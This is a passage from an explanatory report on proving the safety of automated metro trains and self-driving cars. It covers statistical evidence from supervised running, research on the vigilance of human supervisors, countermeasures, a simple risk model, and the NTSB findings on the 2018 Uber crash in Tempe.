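- There must be no accidents, since a single one destroys the confidence that the method has built up.

Bishop and colleagues name self-driving metro trains among the favourable cases, because the trains run in a simple, protected environment and their makers avoid changing critical functions. For a car sold to the public, they don't expect anyone to have much confidence that the software is free of dangerous faults. They suggest using a low limit on the car's accident rate instead, but the simple version of their method then works only for early testing with a few vehicles.

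The weak point is the starting probability. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. The developers of both had spent a great deal on checking. A later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can go wrong. If the starting probability is too optimistic, the passengers and bystanders in the first stage bear the risk.

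### The person and the machine together

During supervised running, a person can step in, so the accident record measures the machine and the supervisor together. The calculations so far have treated the running record as evidence about the machine alone.

The catch probability, c, is the chance that the supervisor notices a dangerous failure and corrects it in time. If the automation fails dangerously λ times per hour, accidents happen at a rate of λ(1 − c) per hour. An accident-free period of n hours therefore limits λ(1 − c) to about 3/n, but limits λ only to about 3/(n(1 − c)).

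If the supervisors on the metro line catch 90% of dangerous failures, an accident-free year is compatible with up to 30 such failures a year. If they catch 99%, it is compatible with up to 300. The better the supervisors are, the weaker an accident-free year is as evidence that the automation is safe. This matters because the railway is going to run the trains without supervisors. Nobody knows very well how likely the supervisors are to catch a dangerous failure.

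This applies only to failures a person could catch. An attendant may have almost no chance of catching a signalling failure like the one at Fort Totten. If so, the accident record is nearly the same with or without the attendant, but it is far too short to prove anything about failures that rare.

### Counting and replaying interventions

The obvious remedy is to count the failures the supervisor caught. Companies testing road vehicles record each time the safety driver takes over, which the industry calls a disengagement. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers can then work out what the car would have done without the driver, and whether it would have crashed.

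To replay an incident in simulation, engineers start from the positions and speeds recorded just before the driver took over. They remove the driver's action and let the software keep driving, while models predict how other road users would have reacted. They usually have to run several versions, because a pedestrian might have stopped or kept walking. They then sort the takeovers into those that prevented a crash and those that made no difference.

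This is easier on a railway because the train can only continue along the track. Suppose that attendants on the metro line make 40 emergency stops in a year, and engineers conclude from the train's speed and braking distance that four of the stops prevented a collision. The accident count is still zero, but the line now has four dangerous failures in 197,100 train-hours, and the 95% upper bound rises from 1.5 to about 4.6 per 100,000 train-hours. The engineers also have four specific problems to fix, which are probably more useful to know about than the revised bound.

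Replays of takeovers miss the failures that nobody noticed. If a car passes too close to a cyclist while the safety driver is looking elsewhere, there is no takeover to replay. Engineers can search the logs for hard braking and narrow gaps, but this works only if the sensors detected the cyclist. A replay can also be incomplete, because a pedestrian the car never detected won't appear in the simulated scene unless someone adds them from the driver's account or separate video.

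The simulated people are another source of error. Once the simulated car does something the real car didn't, the recording no longer shows how other people would have behaved, so the simulation has to model them. If the model assumes that drivers always brake promptly, many real dangers will appear harmless.

Trends in takeovers are also hard to interpret, because takeovers can become rarer when the software improves, when the company moves to easier streets, or when safety drivers come to trust the car and wait longer before taking over. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied models of software improvement to 51 months of takeovers in Waymo's public road tests, during which the company kept updating the software. A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), illustrates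 the risks of extrapolating such trends to support a safety claim. Takeover counts are much more useful for finding faults than for predicting how often the car would crash without a safety driver.

### What a software change does to earlier evidence

When engineers fix a fault found during supervised running, the hours already on record came from the old software, and the fix may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The only way they saw to be confident in a fix was to run the new version for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

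Even good fixes bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, and those that remain late in a test are mostly ones the test is bad at finding. In tests of a command and control system cited by Littlewood and Strigini, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

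The strictest response is to reset n to zero after every change. If the metro line updates its driving software every six months, its upper bound can never fall below 3/98,550, or about 3 in 100,000 per hour, however many years it runs. A car company that retrains its software every month would have an even higher bound for the same amount of driving. This is one reason supervised running proves more about trains, whose makers change critical software as little as possible, than about robotaxis.

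Discarding all the old evidence is usually too strict. If the developer can show that a change has not made the system less safe, the old record can be treated as a record of the new version, and any error will only understate the new version's safety. This is easier to show for a corrected door timer than for a retrained driving model. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system might only make its failure rate rise and fall, without lasting improvement.

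Researchers are still working out how much an earlier driving record should count after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven through autumn and winter in one city and now faces different hazards there in spring and summer, even if its software is unchanged. The paper combines the earlier record with weighted evidence from the new season, which reduces the amount of new driving needed. It also notes that existing standards don't specify how strongly past judgements should influence a claim made after a change.

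Removing the supervisor also changes the operation, because controllers have to deal with the alarms and door faults that someone on board used to handle. Years of attended running provide few examples of this. To gather more, the operator has to run trains with none of its staff on board, first without passengers and then with passengers on a few trains or for a few hours a day.

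## How attention holds up when people watch automation

A supervisor's catch probability is very hard to measure on the job because dangerous failures are so rare. On a metro line with four dangerous failures in 197,100 train-hours, a supervisor who watches for 1,500 hours a year would meet one about every 33 years. Researchers instead study people watching for much more frequent events, usually in a laboratory or simulator. These experiments show fairly clearly what makes attention worse, but they can't give a catch probability for a real train.

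### The first 15 minutes

During the Second World War, British radar operators seemed to miss more targets the longer they stayed on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, once a second. In each half-hour of a two-hour session, the pointer made 12 jumps of double the usual length, and the person watching had to press a key after each one. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Mackworth reported that people missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that.

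In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) review later research and report that most of this vigilance decrement comes even sooner, in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off for the next 30 to 90. If the same is true in a train cab, a supervisor who changes over every two hours, as Helsinki's drivers did, spends most of each turn at the lower level.

Psychologists disagree about why attention fades when people watch automation. According to the underload theory, watching is so dull that the mind wanders. According to the overload theory, sustaining attention is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, think that both theories may be right about different kinds of fatigue, with passive fatigue coming from having too little to do and active fatigue from sustained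 effort. They also point out that nobody has clearly defined the resource that is supposed to run out, and that the brain uses almost the same amount of energy at rest as during a task. The cause matters because giving a supervisor more to do should relieve passive fatigue but could make active fatigue worse.

The people watching Mackworth's clock still caught nearly three-quarters of the hand's double jumps at the end of two hours, which is better than the experiment's reputation suggests. But they had nothing else to do, and they knew another jump would come within minutes. A train supervisor may wait years for a dangerous failure and doesn't know what it will look like.

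### Over one session

Studying automation complacency requires a different kind of experiment, because complacency depends on how the machine has behaved so far. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simplified flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

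After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught roughly a third of its failures, while people with the varying system caught roughly four-fifths. When watching the gauges was their only task, however, people detected failures very well with either system. Complacency in this experiment therefore came largely from dividing attention between tasks. Checking a steady machine less often is a sensible way for a busy person to save effort while it works, but it makes failures easier to miss.

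On a railway, this should affect a driver who also handles the radio, the doors and the timetable more than a person at the front of a GoA2.5 train, who mainly watches the line. That person is more likely to get bored. Taking away other tasks to improve attention may therefore reduce this effect but increase boredom.

McWilliams and Ward reviewed 20 studies of people supervising partly automated cars. Drivers generally reported less workload and felt less engaged than when they drove manually. Researchers commonly inferred a loss of vigilance when drivers responded more slowly to a hazard or automation failure than they did in manual driving or earlier in the same drive.

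Eighteen of the 20 studies used simulators, and no drive lasted more than an hour. One study had ten critical events in ten minutes. On real roads, one analysis found that a more advanced system needed the driver only every 150 to 250 miles. Nine studies gave each driver a single event, which is more realistic but can't show how one person's detection changes over time. The review also left out studies in which drivers could use a phone or do other tasks, so it describes people who were at least trying to watch.

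People who stop supervising automation may still be looking out of the window, but at things other than the road. In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), 27 people drove a simulated highway for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with automation, then took a surprise memory test on the billboards they had passed. They had looked at more billboards with the automation on, and recognised more of them. The paper also describes another experiment, in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving by hand and 64% with automation.

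Not every study finds a loss of attention. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, put 23 people in a prototype car on a test track for three 17-minute rides. At Level 3, where the car would ask for help when needed, they were about 0.8 points sleepier on a nine-point scale than when driving manually. At Level 2, where they had to supervise constantly, their workload did not differ measurably from manual driving. An active duty to watch may keep people alert for a while, although 17 minutes in a new kind of car is an easy test of that.

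### Train drivers

Much of the rail research comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which has a train simulator with a real control panel. Brandenburger and Jipp (2017), in *Effects of Expertise for Automatic Train Operations*, found that 26 train drivers reacted more slowly to unexpected critical events when speed control was automatic than when it was manual. More experienced drivers were better at matching their reliance on the automation to how reliable it was, but the resulting difference in their reactions was only a trend. Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017), in *Countering train driver fatigue in automatic train operation*, found that fatigue rose significantly among 26 drivers during a two-hour simulator session.

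The best-known result comes from *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation* (Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp, 2019), which divided 32 professional drivers into groups that each worked at one grade of automation for two hours. The drivers rated their sleepiness before and after. Those at GoA2 reported more fatigue than those at a high grade of automation, which other papers identify as GoA3. The high-automation group reported a higher workload.

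Fan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Types, Risk Factors, Consequences, and Detection Methods of Train Driver Fatigue*, treat this as a reason to skip GoA2 and go straight from manual driving to GoA3. The experiment doesn't quite support that, because its high-automation group worked as operators in a control centre, not as attendants on the train. They monitored trains and drove them remotely when the system requested help during disruptions. The result is good evidence that dealing with varied requests is less tiring than staring at a track, but it is little evidence of how tiring an onboard attendant's job would be.

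Less fatigue also doesn't guarantee better detection. *Remote Control of Automation* (Brandenburger, 2021), a doctoral thesis that draws on several of these experiments, reports that drivers became more fatigued and responded worse to failures when GoA2 was combined with monotony, and that performance improved again at high grades of automation. But Brandenburger explains in a later essay for the EU's rail agency (ERA, 2022) that a comparable performance measure for GoA3 was missing when the data were collected. The evidence for a fatigue benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence for a safety benefit.

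In the report by Dressler and colleagues, Mattias Holmgren compared a driver's tasks at GoA1 and GoA2 and concluded that automatic driving on Sweden's Iron Ore Line would expose drivers to more underload, fatigue, boredom and loss of skill. This was a desk analysis, so it did not measure how large these problems would be.

Manual drivers are an imperfect standard of comparison. Fan and colleagues cite research that places the workload of manual train driving in the underload range, so automatic driving takes work away from people who often had too little already. Leach (2024) reports in *Exploring the effectiveness of driver attention and alertness monitoring devices* that a 2018 study by the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the British rail industry's safety body, found that lost alertness or attention was a factor in 49% of the cases where trains passed signals at danger.

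If fatigue reliably produced physical signs, a railway could detect it before a driver missed anything. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (*Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, 2026) looked for such signs in 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six others on a real track in Saxony. Each person drove for 15 minutes, did an hour of memory exercises meant to tire them, and drove for another 15 minutes. Average sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 5.5 on a nine-point scale in the simulator and from 2.2 to 3.3 on the track.

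In both places, the drivers' breathing slowed and the time between their heartbeats varied more, as the researchers had expected. Brain waves did not change in the expected direction, and blinks lasted almost exactly as long as before. Bosch and colleagues recommend heart-rate variability and breathing as the most promising measures, but none of their statistical tests was significant, so even these need a larger trial.

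The test conditions also differed from GoA2 work. The memory exercises tired people through mental effort, whereas GoA2 is more likely to tire them through lack of it, and the drivers on the real track controlled their speed by hand. Drivers felt sleepier on the second drive but responded faster to orange targets beside the line, possibly because they had learned what to look for.

### Weeks and months

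Getting used to a system can affect drivers' attention more than getting tired does. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021) describes a study by Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. The researchers lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks and filmed them driving. Ten had a Volvo that could steer and control its speed, and ten had a Range Rover that controlled only its speed.

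At first the volunteers were about as attentive with automation as without it. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, when the car was steering. They were about 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Only ten people drove each car, so these ratios are rough. The cameras recorded inattention, which does not show that drivers missed hazards.

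In a later month-long study by the same institute, 14 people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot assistance system. They learned to respond to the car's attention reminders before these escalated but kept doing other things between reminders, so they were learning to keep the reminders from escalating at least as much as to supervise the car.

Drivers in both studies could relax because the cars usually drove without needing help. An employer can ban phones and check that supervisors aren't using them, but paid supervisors also get used to a machine that usually works. This happened to the safety driver who was looking down before a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A year of supervised running gives people much more time to form habits than any of these experiments did.

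### Years

Over years, a supervisor may also forget how to do the job the machine has taken over. Airline pilots are the best group to study because they have supervised autopilots for decades and still have to land the plane if the autopilot fails. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off.

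The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, even among those who said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying. Without the usual displays, they struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position, decide on the next navigation step and recognise a failed instrument. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills better if they follow what the automation is doing instead of letting their minds drift. The study tested each pilot once, so it could not track anyone's skills as they faded.

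Loss of skill matters for a GoA2 driver, who may have to drive by hand in a disruption after months of automatic running. A person with only a stop button has less handling skill to lose, but must still judge whether a shape beside the track is a bush or a child, and know what to do once the train has stopped. On the Kashii Line, the staff at the front need no driver's licence, so they have to learn those skills in training.

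### Why a dead-man's pedal doesn't measure attention

Railways have long used devices that stop the train if the driver stops responding. The simplest is a dead-man's handle, which the driver has to keep pressed, but a heavy object can also hold it down. The German Federal Railway therefore adopted SIFA, a version that also requires movement. The driver holds down a pedal or button and must let it up at least every 30 seconds. Otherwise a lamp lights, a horn sounds 2.5 seconds later, and the train brakes 2.5 seconds after that. The train also brakes if the driver lets go for more than five seconds.

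*The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) reports interviews with about 50 drivers. The drivers found they could work the pedal "instinctively" after a few days, and within months it was second nature. Some described drivers with their eyes closed, snoring, who still released the pedal several times before the horn could sound. Most drivers settled into a steady rhythm, usually of 10 to 20 seconds, and kept it up while concentrating on other things.

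The researchers then reproduced this in a dark, silent room. Volunteers worked a real SIFA pedal for 160 minutes with their eyes closed while electrodes recorded their brain activity. One volunteer's brain waves showed deep drowsiness and light sleep, yet that person kept releasing the pedal in time and never triggered a warning.

In the recordings, the brain briefly became more active just before a release, then sank back towards sleep. The volunteers had apparently learned to rouse themselves on schedule, just long enough to move a foot. This works because the task is always the same and comes every 15 seconds. A person can step onto the track at any time, and the right response takes more than a practised movement.

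Peter and colleagues published sample recordings rather than a count, so their study shows that people can do this but not how often drivers do. Operating the pedal was also the volunteers' only task, but in the team's earlier road experiments, drowsy people kept operating a simulated SIFA properly while their driving got noticeably worse.

Other equipment can also defeat an alertness device, which is meant to brake the train when the crew becomes inactive. After two American freight trains collided in 2014, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew of one had fallen asleep. An automatic horn had kept resetting the device. Alertness devices are still useful when a driver collapses, which the original dead man's handle was designed for.

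### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising automation might be a badly designed job, however conscientious the supervisor. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft.

The argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to replace them. But the designer also makes mistakes, which can become a major source of operating problems. The designer can also automate only the tasks he or she knows how to, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks that nobody chose to suit human abilities.

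A human supervisor has to watch for problems and take over when one occurs. Taking over needs physical skill, which fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a beginner. It also needs knowledge of the process, which is hard to learn in a classroom and hard to recall if seldom used. Finally, the supervisor needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. The takeover will probably also demand more skill than normal work, because the automation has probably failed in an unusual situation.

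Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, argued that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore do the basic monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, it is hard to see why a person's judgement should be good enough to approve those decisions. The operator can't check them as fast as the computer makes them, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

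Automation removes the easy parts of the job and makes the hard parts harder. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training. This need can go unnoticed with the first generation of supervisors, who learned the work by doing it manually, but their successors won't have that experience.

Most of this still holds, but the half-hour limit is too strong, because Mackworth's watchers got worse at the task without becoming useless. The argument about taking over also depends on what the person has to do. Bainbridge accepted that a system can shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap, and that the difficult cases are processes that someone must keep going, such as an aircraft in flight. A train is closer to a system that can shut itself down. The argument about watching still applies fully to trains,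 since the person at the front is there for the hazards that no alarm detects.

### Supervisors who stay effective

Fridman and colleagues (2019) reported a more encouraging result in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They fitted cameras and recorders to the cars of 21 Tesla owners, who drove 323,384 miles, 112,427 of them with Autopilot on. They then examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot handed over control or the driver took it, and picked out those where the situation had become tricky. The drivers had generally noticed the trouble and responded in time. Fridman and colleagues called this "functional vigilance", meaning that the drivers were attentive enough when they needed to be, whatever they did in between.

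This is strong evidence against the idea that people inevitably stop supervising. It is more relevant than a questionnaire about sleepiness because it comes from months of ordinary driving on real roads and measures what drivers did when they had to intervene.

However, the study can't show that supervision is safe enough. Based on the figures in *Driving to Safety*, an average American driver would have about 0.2 reported crashes in 112,427 miles, so even a crash-free record over that distance would prove very little. The drivers were also enthusiasts who had bought the cars themselves, so they may not be typical.

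The owners also had plenty of practice. Autopilot switched off or the driver took over about every six miles on average. Many of these occasions were routine, such as leaving a highway, but the owners had frequent reminders of what the system could not do. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people likewise stayed alert when the machine's reliability kept changing. Bainbridge worried about machines that almost never need help. Her concern is compatible with these results, since a supervisor may do well with a mediocre system and get worse as it improves.

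### Countermeasures

Cameras can detect some of what a dead-man's pedal misses. Leach reports that after Croydon's trams in south London adopted driver monitoring, fatigue events fell by 75% and distraction events by 30%. Drivers' own reports of incidents rose by 300%, which may be a good sign if they had come to trust the company with that information. Leach gives only percentages and no comparison group, and Croydon's drivers operate the trams themselves, so the effect may differ for someone who only watches.

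The Rail Safety and Standards Board chose a camera system for a 12-month trial with three main-line train companies. The system detects microsleeps and eyes that turn away from the track, and sounds an alarm in the cab. For the first month it was to record without sounding the alarm, to provide a baseline. Such a camera can detect a supervisor who is dozing or reading a phone, but it will probably miss one who is looking at the track while thinking about something else.

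Shorter watches help with tiredness more than with the early loss of vigilance. Fan and colleagues cite accident records from Taiwan for 1996 to 2006, in which the risk of an accident doubled after four hours of continuous driving, so a limit well below four hours seems sensible. But vigilance falls in the first 15 minutes, and to avoid that a railway would have to relieve its supervisors several times an hour, which is hardly practical on a moving train. The time of day may matter more than the length of the watch. Fan and colleagues also cite a study in which the risk of severe sleepiness was 6 to 14 times higher on night shifts than on day shifts.

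A second supervisor adds less protection when both people tend to lapse at the same time. If each catches 70% of failures and their lapses are independent, together they miss only 9%. But the same quiet night can wear down both, and each may rely on the other. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors: are crews better than individuals?*, compared pairs with people working alone in a flight simulation. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation failed to point out. In the 2014 freight collision, both people in the cab were asleep.

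One argument for planting test events for supervisors to find is that people miss more targets when targets are rare, in tasks like searching baggage images. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images and 30% of targets that appeared in one image in a hundred. Test events would also give supervisors more chances to earn rewards for detection. Chong and Baldwin describe experiments in which rewards for good performance improved vigilance or delayed fatigue.

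Bainbridge warned against planting failures in the automation itself, because operators would then stop trusting it. Planting harmless objects beside the line avoids this problem. Bosch and colleagues placed orange fences beside their closed track in Saxony, and drivers had to sound the horn when they saw one. Such tests could also help estimate the catch probability. By the rule of three, a group of supervisors who spot 60 out of 60 planted objects probably misses no more than about 5% of them. They would probably still do worse with real hazards, which are rarer and less conspicuous.

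Regular manual driving keeps up both skill and attention. Bainbridge suggested a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested the effect on attention. Participants were poor at noticing automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then did the automated task by hand for ten minutes, and they caught significantly more failures once the automation was back on. Railways can easily arrange this, at least on trains that still have a cab and a qualified driver, though JR Kyushu couldn't do it with its unlicensed staff. Train protection also guards against many of the errors that an out-of-practice driver might make.

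Automation can also hand work back when the person seems to need it. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues tested this with 14 professional air traffic controllers in a simulator (*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, 2019). A system tracked the controllers' brain waves and eye movements and, when their vigilance dropped, handed some of the automated tasks back to them. Each controller worked one scenario with the system on and one with it off. They stayed more involved in the work with it on, and measures of their performance agreed with the brain and eye recordings.

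In a train cab, sensors would be an unreliable way to decide when a driver should take manual control. Vibration disconnected some of Bosch and colleagues' sensors on the real track, and the brain-wave measures didn't follow the drivers' sleepiness even in the simulator. A timetable that gives every driver ten minutes of manual control would need no sensors.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to the human factors profession, which had adopted it. They argue that the profession's standard solutions of training, procedures, design and more automation can add to the problems they are meant to solve. If an attention alarm goes off too often, for example, the supervisor learns to ignore it, and if it hardly ever goes off, someone has to check that it still works.

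## When a supervisor lowers the risk and when one raises it

People tend to watch a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable. Improving the automation may therefore make accidents rarer or more common, depending on whether the machine improves faster than its supervisors' attention declines. Supervisors can also cause accidents, for example by taking control from a machine that was operating safely.

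### A simple model of the risk

As before, λ is the number of dangerous automation failures per hour and c is the catch probability. Let m be the number of accidents per hour that the supervisor causes and the automation alone would have avoided. Then:

accident rate = λ(1 − c) + m

λ has to include every dangerous situation that the automation would not handle, even if all the equipment is working. For a train without obstacle detection, that includes each person on the track whom the train would hit if nobody intervened.

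The term λ(1 − c) follows Koopman and Osyk's *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They treat the test car and its safety driver as one system, and argue that the driver's ability to catch failures depends on how often failures occur. Supervising can therefore get harder as the software improves.

Suppose an early version of a self-driving system fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and its supervisors, who are used to trouble, catch 95% of the failures. Leaving m aside, the accident rate is 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 per 100,000 hours. Engineers then make the system five times as reliable, so that it fails once in 5,000 hours. The supervisors relax and catch only 60% of the failures. The accident rate is now 0.0002 × 0.4, or 8 per 100,000 hours, which is 60% higher than before.

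Accidents rose because the share of failures that the supervisors missed grew eightfold, from 5% to 40%, while failures became only five times rarer. If the supervisors had caught 75% of failures, accidents would have stayed level.

The effect has a limit, because a miss rate that starts at 5% can rise at most twentyfold, to 100%. Once the system fails less than once in 20,000 hours, there are fewer accidents than the original 5 per 100,000 hours even if the supervisor is asleep. The risk is highest in the middle stage, when the system is reliable enough that supervisors relax but still fails often enough that they have to step in.

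Even in that stage, the supervisors are worth having. Without them, the improved system would have 20 accidents per 100,000 hours instead of 8. The accident rate is λ without a supervisor and λ − λc + m with one, so supervisors lower the risk only while λc is greater than m, meaning they prevent more accidents than they cause.

The table adds a third, far more reliable version of the system. All figures are illustrative, and accidents and m are given per 100,000 hours.

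| System fails dangerously once in | Catch probability | Accidents without a supervisor | With a supervisor, m = 0 | With a supervisor, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 95% | 100 | 5 | 6 |
| 5,000 hours | 60% | 20 | 8 | 9 |
| 100,000 hours | 30% | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

In the last row, with m at 1, the supervisor prevents 0.3 accidents and causes 1, so removing the supervisor would make the system safer. Even a supervisor who caught every failure would cause as many accidents as they prevented, so better attention would not be enough to lower the risk.

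If train protection meets its target of one dangerous failure in a billion hours, a supervisor who is there only to catch those failures would have to cause less than one accident in a billion hours to lower the risk. Nobody could show that a supervisor's rate is that low. The safety case for keeping staff on a train therefore has to rest on more frequent dangers, such as people on the track.

For road tests, Koopman and Osyk want a company to show that its safety drivers are alert and can respond in time, that they handle failures adequately, and that people can supervise the car's pattern of failures. The last requirement is unusual because a company can stop meeting it by improving its software. The company therefore probably needs to tighten the rules for safety drivers in the middle stage, even though the car is getting better.

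### Why c and m are hard to measure

A company can count the failures that its supervisors catch, but it learns about many of the misses only through accidents. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 5,000 hours, the company needs about 300,000 supervised hours to observe 60 of them. If the supervisors catch 60% of those, the other 24 will be accidents. The resulting estimate of the catch probability would still be rough, because 36 catches out of 60 is consistent with a true value from about 47% to 72%. It would also be an average over a long period in which the software and the supervisors' habits had both changed.

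The rate of accidents that supervisors cause is harder still to measure. At an m of 1 per 100,000 hours, a supervisor who works 1,500 hours a year would cause one accident every 67 years. It can also be unclear who caused an accident. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board went through the company's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), counts 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in automated mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the others, an oncoming car entered the test car's lane, and the safety driver took over, steered away and hit a parked car. This counts towards m only if the software would have avoided both cars. If it would have hit the oncoming one, the safety driver may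 have prevented a much worse crash.

The formula also uses the same probability of catching a failure for every kind of failure, although a supervisor may spot nearly every blocked door and almost no signalling faults. An operator would do better to apply the formula to each kind separately and add the results, giving more weight to the accidents that do the most harm.

### What a catch requires

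To catch a failure, a supervisor has to notice it, have enough time left, have controls that work, and have permission to use them. If each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold, then:

c = P(notices) × P(has time) × P(has working controls) × P(may act)

If each of the four chances is 90%, the catch probability c is only 66%. For c to reach 95%, the four chances have to average nearly 99%. If any of them is zero, c is zero too, so a company gains nothing by training its supervisors to be more alert if they have no suitable controls. Accidents show how each of these conditions can fail.

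### Noticing: Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from any crosswalk and had drugs in her blood that can impair judgement. One safety driver was in the car. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera:

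| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
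| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Uber had not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though the company's training prepared safety drivers for this.

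The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The driver spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where the phone was. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking, which was enough time to prevent the collision. The street lighting was adequate and nothing blocked the view. The controls worked, and Uber had instructed its drivers to take over in an emergency, but the driver did not notice the woman in time.

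The NTSB called the driver's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The driver had covered this route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times, so the driver had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. But the driver was also deliberately breaking the rules by watching television on a phone, which an employer can detect. The crash is better evidence of what happens when nobody checks on supervisors than of the limits of a person who is trying to pay attention.

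Uber's cars had cameras pointing at the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Over about ten months they still found 18 drivers breaking the rule on phone use, and the company retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had received an award for good performance a few months before the crash.

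Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber car carried two people. One sat ready to take over while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that this change removed a second person who could watch the road and whose presence reminded the driver to do the same, and that it gave the driver an occasional reason to look away.

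Suppose that two people together catch 80% of dangerous failures and one person alone catches 60%. Under the formula, going from two people to one doubles the accidents per hour, because the share of failures missed rises from 20% to 40%. If the company uses the people it has freed to run twice as many cars, the number of accidents per year doubles again.

### How a supervisor can make the machine worse

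Because Uber was relying on the safety driver, the Tempe car did not brake when its software predicted a collision. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had the software wait one second in an emergency to let the software check the hazard or the driver take over. The driver got no alert when that second began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision when it ended, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but did not brake hard to soften the impact.

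Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a closed-course test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the standard car would have avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

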